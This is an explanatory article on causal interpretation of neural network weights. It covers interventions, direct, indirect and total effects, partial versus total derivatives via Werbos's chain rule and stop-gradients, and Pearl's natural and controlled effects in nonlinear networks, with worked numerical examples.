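# Causal interpretation of neural network weights, and direct versus total effects

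## What do weights, interventions and direct and total effects mean?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small functions arranged in layers. Numbers called weights set how strongly each small function influences the next, and training adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A drawing of a network looks much like the causal diagrams that statisticians and epidemiologists use, with circles joined by arrows and a number on each arrow. In a causal diagram, the number gives the strength of an effect. Whether a weight can be read the same way depends on which effect is meant. Causal inference, the field concerned with defining and measuring effects, provides the terms for distinguishing between effects.

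### Units, weights and activations

A *unit*, or neuron, is the smallest working part of a network. For each input, it takes a single value, its *activation*. To compute that value, the network multiplies the activation of each earlier unit by a *weight*, adds up the products, adds a constant (the *bias*) and passes the sum through an *activation function*. A common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

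Suppose a unit receives input from two earlier units with activations 2 and 1, through weights 0.5 and −3, and has a bias of 1. The sum is 0.5 × 2 − 3 × 1 + 1 = −1, so after ReLU the unit's activation is 0. If the second earlier unit's activation were 0 instead of 1, the sum and the activation would both be 2. The sum would rise by 3, as expected from the weight of −3, but the activation would rise by only 2, because ReLU turned the original sum of −1 into 0.

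Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the same recipe for a whole layer at once:

a(l) = σ( W(l) a(l−1) + b(l) )

Here a(l) is the list of activations in layer l, W(l) is the table of weights from the previous layer, b(l) is the list of biases and σ is the activation function. The network is *feedforward* because values move only from the input layer towards the output layer. After training, the weights and biases stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input.

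Language models use a more elaborate feedforward design, the transformer. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability for each token that might come next. At every token position, the model maintains a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard design, in which each layer adds the outputs of an attention layer and an MLP layer to the stream. An attention layer consists of several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier token positions. An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) is a small network of the ordinary kind just described, applied to one position at a time. At the end, a final table of weights turns the stream into a score for each possible token, called a *logit*, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities.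 Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, an early layer's output can reach the logits directly along the stream or through later layers that take the stream as input.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, each stating how that variable gets its value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a homely example in a gas grill:

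- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and meat that scores 3 is well done. Each equation has the effect on the left and its causes on the right, so the equals sign has a direction, unlike in ordinary algebra. Variables that get their values from outside the model, such as the knob and the igniter, are called *exogenous*. The gas level, the flame and the state of the meat are *endogenous*, because the equations determine their values.

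An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the equation that normally sets it and leaving the other equations alone. Suppose the gas is on, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and there is meat on the grill, so the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now somebody forces the flame down to 1. To find the result, we replace the flame equation with Flame = 1 and solve again. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3 because intervening on a variable does not change its causes.

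Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Someone who sees a low flame can reasonably guess that the knob is low, unless they forced the flame low themselves, in which case they learn nothing about the knob. In the standard notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, forcing the flame low is written do(Flame = 1).

A feedforward network fits the definition with little adjustment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a network of three equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations, and Y is the output. X is exogenous and the other variables are endogenous. For example, let H₁ = ReLU(2X), H₂ = ReLU(H₁ − 1) and Y = 3H₂. An input of 1 gives H₁ = 2, H₂ = 1 and Y = 3. Forcing H₂ to 0 changes Y to 0 and leaves H₁ at 2. Forcing H₁ to 4 instead changes H₂ to 3 and Y to 9. Setting a unit to zero is therefore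 an intervention in the technical sense. Researchers call it an *ablation* when the aim is to remove a component's contribution, and they also ablate by substituting an average or a value from another input.

Bleher makes the same identification for each unit, where the weights, biases and activation function together determine the structural equations. A weight is therefore a coefficient in an equation rather than a variable, and intervening on a unit does not change the weights leading out of it.

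The causal structure of a neural network is much easier to study than that of most systems. An epidemiologist has to infer the equations from patchy data and can rarely intervene at will. McGrath and colleagues remark that the difficulties are almost the reverse for a network. Researchers know every equation down to the individual parameter, can intervene as often as they like, and can see every variable at once, but there are enormous numbers of variables and their meaning isn't obvious.

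Researchers also have to choose which variables to include. In the causal-model literature, one variable is a *direct* cause of another only relative to the set of variables in the model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. In Asiaee's chain, H₁ acts on Y through H₂. If a researcher leaves H₂ out of the model, H₁ becomes a direct cause of Y, though the network hasn't changed. Similarly, which effects count as direct in a transformer can depend on whether it is described unit by unit or layer by layer. McGrath and colleagues used layers in their experiments but conceded that this was probably too coarse to capture everything of interest.

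### Direct, indirect and total effects

The philosopher Germund Hesslow published the best-known example of a cause that works along two routes in 1976, as an objection to the theory that causes always make their effects more probable. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots in the vessels), but so can pregnancy, which the pills prevent. In the version Hitchcock (2003) gives in *Of Humean Bondage*, the pill lowers the overall chance of thrombosis among young non-smoking women who are fertile and sexually active. Hitchcock argues that it is correct to say both that the pill causes thrombosis and that it prevents it, because the two descriptions concern different effects.

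An example with invented figures shows the difference. In a group of 10,000 women, half will become pregnant if none of them uses the pill. The background risk of thrombosis is 2 in 10,000. Pregnancy adds 20 in 10,000 to a woman's risk, and taking the pill adds 3 in 10,000.

| Pill | Pregnancies | Expected cases of thrombosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5,000 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Yes | 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Yes | held at 5,000 | 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 |
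| No | held at 0 | 2 |

The *total effect* of the pill is the change in thrombosis cases when the women take it and every variable it affects can change too. Here cases fall from 12 to 5, a total effect of −7. The *direct effect* is the change when the women take the pill but every intermediate variable is held fixed. With pregnancies held at 5,000, cases rise from 12 to 15, a direct effect of +3. Pregnancy is the *mediator*, the variable on the path between cause and effect, and the *indirect effect* is the change the pill causes through it. If the women don't take the pill but have the number of pregnancies they would have had with it (none), cases fall from 12 to 2, an indirect effect of −10.

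That last calculation is odder than the one for the direct effect. Pearl (2013) explains why in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001. One can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediators fixed, but there is no variable one can hold fixed to block the direct route and leave the indirect one. His solution was the hypothetical in the table's bottom row, where the cause stays as it was and the mediator takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed. In this example the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the invented risks are additive. When causes interact, the two effects may not add up to the total, and the direct effect depends on the level at which one holds the mediator.

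Whether someone should look at the total or the direct effect depends on the decision they face. Hitchcock imagines a woman, Carla, who is at real risk of pregnancy and refuses the pill for fear of thrombosis. Her reasoning is faulty because refusing the pill raises her risk of thrombosis. The total effect is the relevant one for her choice. He then imagines a drug company that is asked for a safer pill and replies that its product already prevents thrombosis. That reply would be sophistry, because the request concerns the direct effect, which the company's chemists could hope to remove while leaving the contraception intact.

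Pearl adds that the direct effect carries over better to other populations, because it reflects a stable biological relationship, while the total effect depends on how likely the women in a population are to become pregnant. If the invented figures are applied to a population in which nobody would have become pregnant anyway, the direct effect stays at +3, but the total effect changes from −7 to +3. A total effect measured in one population can therefore have the wrong sign for another.

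In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger distinguishes a direct cause from a direct effect. One variable is a direct cause of another if an arrow runs from the first to the second, and the direct effect is the size of the influence along that arrow. The American biologist Sewall Wright was the first to put numbers on such arrows systematically, using path analysis, a method he described in 1921 and had already applied to the coat colours of guinea pigs. Each arrow in his diagrams had a *path coefficient*. Pearl notes that in a linear system this coefficient completely specifies the direct effect, whatever values the other variables are held at. A diagram of a neural network calls to mind this tradition, in which a number on an arrow means a causal effect. But Wright's arrows came from what the investigator already knew, or was willing to assume, about what causes what, rather than from the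 data. His method combined this knowledge and these assumptions with measured correlations.

These definitions also apply to neural networks. To find a unit's total effect on the output, we set the unit to a new value, recompute everything after it, and compare the new output with the original. To find the direct effect, McGrath and colleagues make the same change but hold every other unit at its original value, so the change can reach the output only through the direct path. In a transformer, that path is the residual stream, and the later attention and MLP layers are the mediators.

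### Three things a causal reading of a weight can claim

Hitchcock notes that lung cancer is correlated with stained teeth as well as with smoking, though whitening teeth does not prevent cancer. A small network could be trained to predict lung cancer from a few facts about each patient, including tooth colour but not smoking. If someone found a large positive weight from the tooth-colour input to a hidden unit and called that weight a causal effect, the claim could mean any of three things.

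It could mean that, inside the network, raising the tooth-colour input by one while holding the other inputs fixed increases the sum entering the hidden unit by the weight. This is true and follows from the unit's equation. The activation may change by less, as the ReLU example showed, or not at all.

It could be a claim about the prediction, that darker teeth on the patient's form make the network output a higher risk. This too is a causal claim with a definite answer, which anyone can check by running the network twice with different entries for the teeth. One weight is seldom enough to give that answer, because the input may feed many hidden units, some of which raise the prediction while others lower it. The test also holds the other inputs fixed. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) points out that an ordinary feedforward network has no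 connections among its inputs, so each input has only a direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effect through other inputs is zero. (This description does not count hidden units as variables.) In a network that predicts thrombosis, changing the entry for the pill leaves the entry for pregnancy unchanged, even though taking the pill makes pregnancy less likely.

It could also be a claim about the world, that stained teeth give people cancer. This is false, and the network's success in predicting cancer doesn't support it. Training favours whatever lowers the prediction error, and stained teeth help to predict cancer because smoking causes both. McGrath and colleagues treat the network's own computation as a causal model, and to prevent this misreading they state that they are not claiming networks form causal models of their training data.

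So the same weight can be an effect inside the network, part of an effect on the prediction, and no effect among patients. More computation can settle the first two claims, because we can inspect all of the network's equations. Evidence for the claim about patients has to come from outside the network, from experiments or from the kind of prior causal knowledge that Wright needed to draw his arrows.

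## How does a partial derivative differ from a total derivative through a network?

The pill's effects in the thrombosis example were differences between two numbers of cases. In a network, an effect is often easier to express as a rate, the change in one quantity per unit of change in another. A *partial derivative* is the rate of change of one equation's output with respect to one of its arguments, with the others held constant. A *total derivative* is the rate of change of a later quantity with respect to an earlier one when everything in between responds. The partial derivative measures the direct effect and the total derivative measures the total effect. Hasegawa-Johnson remarks in *Recurrent Neural Nets*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, that introductory calculus classes don't define the two very clearly. Most of the examples below are linear, so the rates hold for changes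 of any size, which isn't generally true of a nonlinear network.

### Werbos's chain rule

Training a network requires knowing how the prediction error would respond to a small change in each weight. *Backpropagation* calculates all of these derivatives in a single backward pass. Paul Werbos developed it for his doctorate at Harvard. He recalls in *Backpropagation Through Time* (1990) that when he presented it to the faculty in 1972, they doubted that such complex calculations were valid. He responded by proving a new chain rule. He wrote that the conventional chain rule for partial derivatives could also work, but only under side conditions that people rarely spelled out.

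His rule applies to an *ordered system*, a list of quantities z₁, z₂, …, zₙ followed by a target T, in which each equation uses only quantities that come earlier in the list. A feedforward network is a system of this kind. The rule is:

∂⁺T/∂zᵢ = ∂T/∂zᵢ + Σ (over all j > i) ∂⁺T/∂zⱼ × ∂zⱼ/∂zᵢ

Werbos calls the derivatives with a plus sign *ordered derivatives*. They are total derivatives, and the ones without a plus sign are ordinary partial derivatives. So the left side is the total effect of zᵢ on the target, and the first term on the right is its direct effect, through the target's own equation. For each quantity zⱼ that comes after zᵢ, the sum includes the direct effect of zᵢ on zⱼ multiplied by the total effect of zⱼ on the target. Each product accounts for all the routes whose first step goes from zᵢ to zⱼ. A route has only one first step, so the rule counts every route once.

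Werbos illustrates this with two equations:

- z₂ = 4z₁
- z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂

The direct effect of z₁ on z₃ is 3, the coefficient in the second equation. But raising z₁ by 1 also raises z₂ by 4, which adds another 5 × 4 = 20 to z₃. The total effect is 3 + 20 = 23. If z₁ goes from 1 to 2, z₂ goes from 4 to 8 and z₃ from 23 to 46. If z₂ were held at 4, z₃ would rise only to 26.

Werbos describes both derivatives in causal language, calling the partial derivative the "direct impact" of one quantity on another and the ordered derivative the "total impact". To find the total impact of z₁, he increases it and recalculates everything that comes later "in the causal ordering we impose on the system". We have to impose the ordering because the algebra doesn't determine it. Rewriting the first equation as z₁ = z₂/4 leaves its solutions unchanged, but z₁ would then respond to z₂, and the total effect of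 z₂ on z₃ would be 5 + 3/4 = 5.75 instead of 5. In a neural network, the program sets the ordering by calculating later activations from earlier ones.

According to Werbos, a programmer can also check any ordered derivative by perturbing zᵢ at the point where the program assigns its value. In the example, adding 0.1 to z₁ at that point changes z₃ from 23 to 25.3, so the ordered derivative is 2.3/0.1 = 23. This is an intervention on z₁. If the programmer instead adds 0.1 to z₁ after the program has calculated z₂, z₃ rises by only 0.3, which gives the direct effect, 0.3/0.1 = 3.

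### Multiplying along paths and adding across them

Werbos's rule can be applied repeatedly to the ordered derivatives on its right side until only partial derivatives are left. The total effect is then a sum with one term for each directed path from zᵢ to the target, and each term is the product of the direct effects along that path. In the example, the path z₁ → z₃ contributes 3 and the path z₁ → z₂ → z₃ contributes 4 × 5 = 20, so the total effect is 23.

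This rule appears in both computer science and causal inference. *Structural Optimal Jacobian Accumulation and Minimum Edge Count are NP-Complete* (2025) credits Bauer with proving it for the derivatives of computer programs. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) defines the total effect in linear causal models in the same way and cites a 1934 paper by Sewall Wright.

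The numbers on the arrows can change with the values of the inputs, and the total derivative then changes too. In *Automatic Differentiation and Backpropagation*, Reps works through the function h = (x + 4y) × ((x + y) × y) at x = 3 and y = 5. He draws each addition and multiplication as a node and labels each arrow with the partial derivative at those values. The three paths from y to h contribute 160, 115 and 184, so the total derivative of h with respect to y is 459.

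Listing the paths one by one soon becomes impossible. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, each layer fully connected to the next, a path from one input to one output passes through one unit in each hidden layer, so there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, paths. A backward pass avoids listing them by storing each unit's total effect on the output and reusing it for earlier units. For one input and one output, this takes only about 90,000 multiplications by weights.

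Hasegawa-Johnson gives two correct forms of the chain rule. One multiplies the partial derivative of each intermediate quantity with respect to the input by the total derivative of the output with respect to that quantity, as Werbos does. The other uses the total derivative first and the partial derivative second. Using total derivatives for both can count the same path more than once, an easy mistake when combining derivatives by hand. Suppose that x affects a with coefficient 2, a affects b with coefficient 3, and b affects the output with coefficient 5, with no other connections. The total effect of x on the output is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Multiplying total effects by total effects gives 2 × 15 = 30 for a and 6 × 5 = 30 for b. Adding them gives 60, which counts the single path once for each intermediate variable.

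### The matrix formula

A matrix can do this bookkeeping for all pairs of variables at once. Let B be the table of direct effects, with the effect of zⱼ on zᵢ in row i and column j. Multiplying B by itself gives, for every pair, the sum over all paths with exactly two edges. B³ covers the paths with three edges, and so on. For Werbos's example, the entries that aren't zero are:

| Effect | B (one edge) | B² (two edges) | Sum |
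|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ on z₂ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| z₂ on z₃ | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| z₁ on z₃ | 3 | 20 | 23 |

In an ordered system with n variables, no path can have more than n − 1 edges, so Bⁿ is zero and the sum comes to an end. This also gives a shortcut. Let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying (I − B) by (I + B + B² + … + Bⁿ⁻¹) cancels everything except I − Bⁿ, which is just I. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of the first, and the matrix of total effects is

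B + B² + B³ + … = (I − B)⁻¹ − I

The final −I removes the "paths" with no edges, which stand for each variable's effect on itself. *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (Tanaka, Yagishita and Miyakawa, 2011) gives the equivalent form (I − B)⁻¹B and credits it to Bollen (1987) and Sobel (1990). It defines the direct effect as a partial derivative and the total effect as the derivative after substituting each equation into the next. Researchers apply the same sum of powers to attribution graphs, which map a language model's computation on a single prompt.

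Engineers have their own version. In Martins and Hwang (2013), in *Review and Unification of Methods for Computing Derivatives of Multidisciplinary Computational Models*, a single matrix equation yields all the standard methods for differentiating simulations. For a program that runs line by line, the equation makes I − B the inverse of the matrix of total derivatives. In Werbos's example the two matrices are:

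| Row | I − B | Its inverse |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| z₂ | −4, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 0 |
| z₃ | −3, −5, 1 | 23, 5, 1 |

The first column of the inverse gives the total effects of z₁ on every variable, which a program can find in one forward pass. The last row gives the total effects of every variable on z₃, which a program can find in one backward pass. Backpropagation works backwards because it finds the effects of a huge number of weights on a single error.

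### When the total effect is zero

If the coefficient of z₁ in the second equation changes from 3 to −20, the equation becomes z₃ = −20z₁ + 5z₂. The path through z₂ still contributes 20, so the total effect is −20 + 20 = 0. Moving z₁ from 1 to 2 leaves z₃ at 0, but with z₂ held at 4, the same move takes z₃ from 0 to −20.

Changing z₁ and letting everything respond leaves z₃ unchanged, even though the two are connected. Someone who saw only this result could easily miss the connection, but they would be right that changing z₁ is no way to change z₃ in this system. The invented thrombosis figures can produce the same result. If 1,500 of the 10,000 women would become pregnant without the pill, the pill would cause three cases of thrombosis and prevent three.

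The direct and indirect effects cancel completely only if the coefficients have exactly the right values. If z₁ affected z₂ with a coefficient of 4.1 instead of 4, the total effect would be 0.5. Partial cancellation doesn't require such precision, and it can leave a small total effect with the opposite sign to the direct effect. For example, if the direct effect were −19 and the indirect effect were still 20, the total effect would be 1.

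A researcher can't work out the direct effect from a single total effect, but can from a complete set of them, by solving the matrix formula for the direct effects. In the cancelling system, the total effects are 4 for z₁ on z₂, 5 for z₂ on z₃ and 0 for z₁ on z₃. Subtracting the effect through z₂ from the total effect of z₁ on z₃ gives the direct effect, 0 − 4 × 5 = −20. This requires intervening on z₂ as well as z₁.

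### What happens when a variable is left out

Substituting 4z₁ for z₂ in the original equations removes z₂ from the model and gives z₃ = 3z₁ + 5 × 4z₁ = 23z₁. The partial derivative of this equation is 23, so the "direct" effect of z₁ on z₃ has risen from 3 to 23, although the total effect is still 23. A direct effect therefore depends on which variables the model includes, while deleting a mediator leaves the total effect unchanged. However, the smaller model can't represent an intervention on z₂.

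Computer scientists call this operation *vertex elimination*. *An Evaluation of Vertex Elimination Strategies for Algorithmic Differentiation* (Crane, Drange and colleagues, 2026) describes how to remove any intermediate quantity from a graph of a computation. The method multiplies the numbers on each pair of incoming and outgoing arrows, then adds the product to the arrow that bypasses the deleted quantity, creating that arrow if necessary. Once every intermediate quantity is gone, the numbers on the arrows from inputs to outputs are the total derivatives. The order of deletion affects the number of multiplications but not the result.

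A longer example shows the direct effect changing step by step. An exercise in Hasegawa-Johnson (2020), in *Partial and Total Derivatives*, has six variables, u, v, w, x, y and z, in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones with a coefficient of 0.1. There are 16 paths from u to z. Deleting the mediators one at a time gives these results:

| Mediators deleted | "Direct" effect of u on z | Total effect of u on z |
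|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.14641 |
| v | 0.11 | 0.14641 |
| v, w | 0.121 | 0.14641 |
| v, w, x | 0.1331 | 0.14641 |
| v, w, x, y | 0.14641 | 0.14641 |

All five numbers in the middle column are correct partial derivatives, each for a different choice of variables. Hasegawa-Johnson warns in slides that a neural network has many implicit variables, so anyone who says they are holding "all other variables constant" needs to specify which ones.

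Martins and Hwang make the same point with a short Fortran program. It takes two inputs, calculates intermediate values and copies one of them into its first output. If every line of the program counts as a variable, the partial derivative of that output with respect to the first input is 0, because the line that sets the output doesn't use that input directly. If only the inputs and outputs count as variables, the partial derivative at the same point is about 0.0866, which is also the total derivative. In their terms, the meaning of a partial derivative depends on which variables are "exposed".

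*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (Shimokawa, 2025) defines the *controlled total effect* as the sum of all the effects that don't pass through a chosen set of variables. This is the total effect when the set is empty and the direct effect when the set contains all the mediators. In the six-variable system, holding only v fixed leaves the eight paths from u to z that avoid v, and their effects add up to 0.1331. Shimokawa proves that any equation in an acyclic linear model can be rewritten in terms of any chosen set of the other variables, with controlled total effects as its coefficients. Leaving out mediators therefore changes what the coefficients measure without making the equation false.

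A direct effect depends on which mediators are listed, and this is a practical problem in ordinary causal research. In *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data*, Chen, Shen and Pan (2025) advise caution in interpreting direct effects because mediators may be unknown, hard to measure or too numerous to account for. A large neural network also has too many mediators to treat one by one, so researchers usually group them into heads, layers or features.

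### Getting both derivatives from software

Ordinary backpropagation computes the total derivative. In Werbos's example, it starts at z₃ and computes z₂'s effect as 5. It then moves back to z₁ and adds the direct effect, 3, to the effect through z₂, 5 × 4, to get 23. The programmer doesn't have to list the paths. Engineering packages can work the same way. OpenMDAO's *Total vs partial derivatives* describes how the user supplies partial derivatives for the parts of a model and the software combines them into total derivatives.

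To get the direct effect, the programmer can apply a *stop-gradient* to the mediator. This instruction lets a value through unchanged when the program runs forwards, but treats it as a constant during differentiation. The second equation becomes

z₃ = 3z₁ + 5 × stop(z₂)

With z₁ at 1, z₂ is still 4 and z₃ is still 23, but the derivative of z₃ with respect to z₁ is now 3 because the backward pass no longer continues through z₂ to z₁. This operation is `detach` in PyTorch and `stop_gradient` in JAX.

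Computing a direct effect requires a stop-gradient on every mediator. In the six-variable system, stop-gradients on v, w, x and y give the direct effect of u on z, which is 0.1. If the programmer omits the one on y, the derivative also includes the path u → y → z, and the result is 0.11. A stop-gradient on v alone gives the controlled total effect, 0.1331. In a transformer, stop-gradients on the outputs of all later attention and MLP layers leave only the path along the residual stream, which gives the direct effect of an earlier component on the logits.

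A stop-gradient changes the derivative without changing any activation. The resulting derivative is the rate of change at the network's current values. To measure the direct effect of a larger change in a nonlinear network, a researcher must rerun the network with the mediators held at their original values.

### Inputs in a layered network

Werbos starts with a general network in which every unit receives input from every unit before it, so inputs can affect an output both directly and through hidden units. The usual layered design is a special case that keeps only the weights between neighbouring layers and fixes the rest at zero. If a layered network has at least one hidden layer, no input connects directly to the output.

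Suppose an input x feeds two hidden units, h₁ = 2x and h₂ = −x, and the output is y = 3h₁ + 4h₂. With both hidden units held fixed, changing x does not change y, so the direct effect is 0. The total effect is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2, and all of it is indirect. The direct effect is 0 for every input in any network where inputs reach the output only through hidden units, whatever the weights are, so it can't be used to tell which inputs matter. Adding a connection straight from x to y with a weight of 1 would make the direct effect 1 and the total effect 3.

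The previous section treated only the inputs and the prediction as variables, so it described each input's effect as entirely direct, which seems to contradict the description here. In the example, omitting h₁ and h₂ as variables leaves y = 2x, and the whole effect of x on y is direct.

Machine learning researchers often write a total derivative with the symbol for a partial one. Hasegawa-Johnson explains that when L is the error and h₁ is a hidden unit, ∂L/∂h₁ usually means the derivative with the other units *in the same layer* held constant, while later layers can change. Units in the same layer of a feedforward network don't feed one another, so holding them constant blocks no paths from h₁ to L, and the result equals the total derivative.

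Partial and total derivatives can differ in a *recurrent network*, which feeds its activations at one time step into the next. Suppose that a hidden unit has the value 1 at the first step, that its value at the second step is half its value at the first, and that the error is half the sum of the squares of the two values. The partial derivative of the error with respect to the first value, with the second held fixed, is 1. The total derivative also includes the first value's effect through the second, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it is 1.25. Backpropagation through time, the subject of Werbos's paper, includes this extra term by working backwards through the time steps as well as the layers.

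## What becomes of direct and total effects when the network is nonlinear?

In a linear system, direct effects are fixed coefficients. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, calls this property effect constancy. Nonlinear systems lack it. If an outcome needs both a cause and a mediator, the cause has no effect when the mediator is at zero and may have a large one when the mediator is high, so no single coefficient can describe its effect. Researchers have tried to apply the linear methods to nonlinear systems, multiplying coefficients along a path or subtracting the direct effect from the total. According to Pearl, these attempts gave distorted and conflicting results.

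Two equations are enough to show the difficulty:

- M = X
- Y = X × M

If Y = XM, raising X from 0 to 1 with M held fixed changes Y by M, so the effect of X depends on the value of M. Products like this are common in language models because an attention head multiplies some activations by quantities it calculates from others. A single ReLU unit can behave the same way. With weights of 1 on X and M and a bias of −1, its activation is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 for the other three combinations of zeros and ones.

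### Controlled and natural effects

In his 2001 paper, Pearl gave definitions that don't rely on coefficients. Let Y(x, m) be the value of Y when we set X to x and M to m, and let M(x) be the value of M when we set only X. For a change in X from 0 to 1, the definitions are:

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Controlled direct effect at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | 0 if m = 0, 1 if m = 1 |
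| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 − 0 = 0 |

For a *controlled* direct effect, the researcher holds the mediator at a chosen level. For the *natural* direct effect, the mediator stays at the value it had before X changed. For the natural indirect effect, only the mediator changes, as in the bottom row of the thrombosis table. Across a group of people or a set of prompts, each effect is the average of the individual effects.

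The idea of holding a mediator at its own untreated value is older than these names. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) traces it to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992). Robins and Greenland used the term "pure direct effect", and Pearl adopted their definition but renamed the effect.

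Pearl describes an equivalent case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because aspirin is held at its level before treatment, which is zero, and the drug does nothing without it. Its controlled direct effect is not zero when aspirin is held at a higher level, where the drug works.

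Whether someone needs the controlled or the natural direct effect depends on what they can change. A doctor who will prescribe everybody a fixed dose of aspirin needs the controlled direct effect at that dose. A manufacturer who wants to remove the headaches that the drug causes needs the natural direct effect. Without those headaches, patients would take only the aspirin they took for other reasons, and the amount would vary from person to person.

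### Why the natural effects may not add up

In the example, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0, but the total effect is 1. Pearl proved that a different identity always holds:

total effect = natural direct effect − natural indirect effect of the reverse change

The reverse change takes X from 1 back to 0, so its natural indirect effect keeps X at 1 and moves M from M(1) to M(0). Written out, the right side is

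[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] − [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1))]

The two copies of Y(1, M(0)) cancel, leaving the total effect. In the example, moving M from 1 to 0 while X stays at 1 lowers Y by 1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect. Subtracting the reverse effect is then the same as adding the forward one, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

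The amount missing from the simple sum is the *interaction*. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write it as

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

Here the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. It accounts for the whole effect because Y changes only if X and M change together.

Pearl gives a less extreme example with hypothetical students. A training programme raises the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. Their pass rates depend on both the programme and the homework:

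| | Less homework | More homework |
|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 20% | 30% |
| With the programme | 40% | 80% |

The programme raises the pass rate from 24% to 70%, a total effect of 46 percentage points. The natural direct effect is 32 points and the natural indirect effect is 3.5 points, leaving an interaction of 10.5 points. There are therefore two correct answers to how much of the improvement is due to homework. If the programme stopped encouraging homework, the gain would shrink by 14 points, about 30% of the total. If students did the extra homework without the programme, they would gain only 3.5 points, about 8% of the total.

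Some authors define the natural indirect effect as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects must sum to the total. In the example with X and M, this would make the indirect effect 1 instead of 0. Pearl objects that an indirect effect defined this way is redundant. He adds that it doesn't describe the same direction of change as the total and direct effects, which makes the direct and indirect routes hard to compare.

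### Derivatives and finite changes

The partial derivative of Y = X × M with respect to X is M. The total derivative also includes the route through M. Since M = X, it is M + X × 1, or 2X. At X = 0, both derivatives are 0, and at X = 1, the partial derivative is 1 and the total derivative is 2. Moving X from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1, which differs from the total derivative at either point.

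By Werbos's chain rule, however, the direct and indirect parts of a total derivative always add up to the total. In this example, they are 1 each at X = 1, and the total derivative is 2. The interaction disappears because it shrinks faster than the direct and indirect effects as the change in X gets smaller. If X rises from 1 to 1.01, the natural direct and indirect effects are 0.01 each and the total effect is 0.0201, which leaves an interaction of only 0.0001.

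Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for smooth functions. The interaction depends on how far the mediator moves, how far everything that bypasses the mediator moves, and the *curvature* of the later computation (how quickly its slopes change). In the example the curvature is 1, so the interaction is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for the full change and 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0001 for the small one. If the later computation is linear apart from a constant, the curvature is zero and the effects add up for a change of any size.

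A derivative can also miss an effect, so a zero derivative does not show that an input or a unit is unimportant. Let Y = ReLU(X − 1). At X = 0 the derivative is 0, because small changes in X leave the unit switched off, but raising X from 0 to 3 raises Y from 0 to 2. A derivative can overstate an effect too. At X = 3 it is 1, so extrapolating from it would predict that lowering X by 3 lowers Y by 3, but Y falls by only 2 before the unit switches off.

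Integrating the total derivative over the whole change in X solves this problem. The derivative of the ReLU is 0 from X = 0 to X = 1 and then 1 from X = 1 to X = 3, so the integral is 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2. For Y = X × M, the total derivative is 2X, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1. Each integral equals the corresponding total effect.

However, integration doesn't settle how much of the effect is direct. Moving from X = 0, M = 0 to X = 1, M = 1 always raises Y by 1, but the split between X and M depends on the route:

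| Route | Direct part, while X changes | Indirect part, while M changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change X first, then M | 0 | 1 |
| Change both together, keeping M = X | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Change M first, then X | 1 | 0 |

If X changes first, it has no effect because M is still 0, and the whole effect is attributed to the later change in M. The direct part on this route is the natural direct effect, and the indirect part is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change with its sign flipped. Pearl's identity is therefore the split that results from changing X first. Only the middle route satisfies M = X at every step, which is a reason to prefer it if the question concerns the system running undisturbed. It still doesn't give the result of holding M at its old value.

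### Natural effects in people and in networks

Natural effects depend on quantities such as Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a treated person whose mediator has the value it would have had without treatment. This is a *nested counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened that contains another such statement. Nobody can both receive a treatment and go without it, so researchers can't observe this quantity directly.

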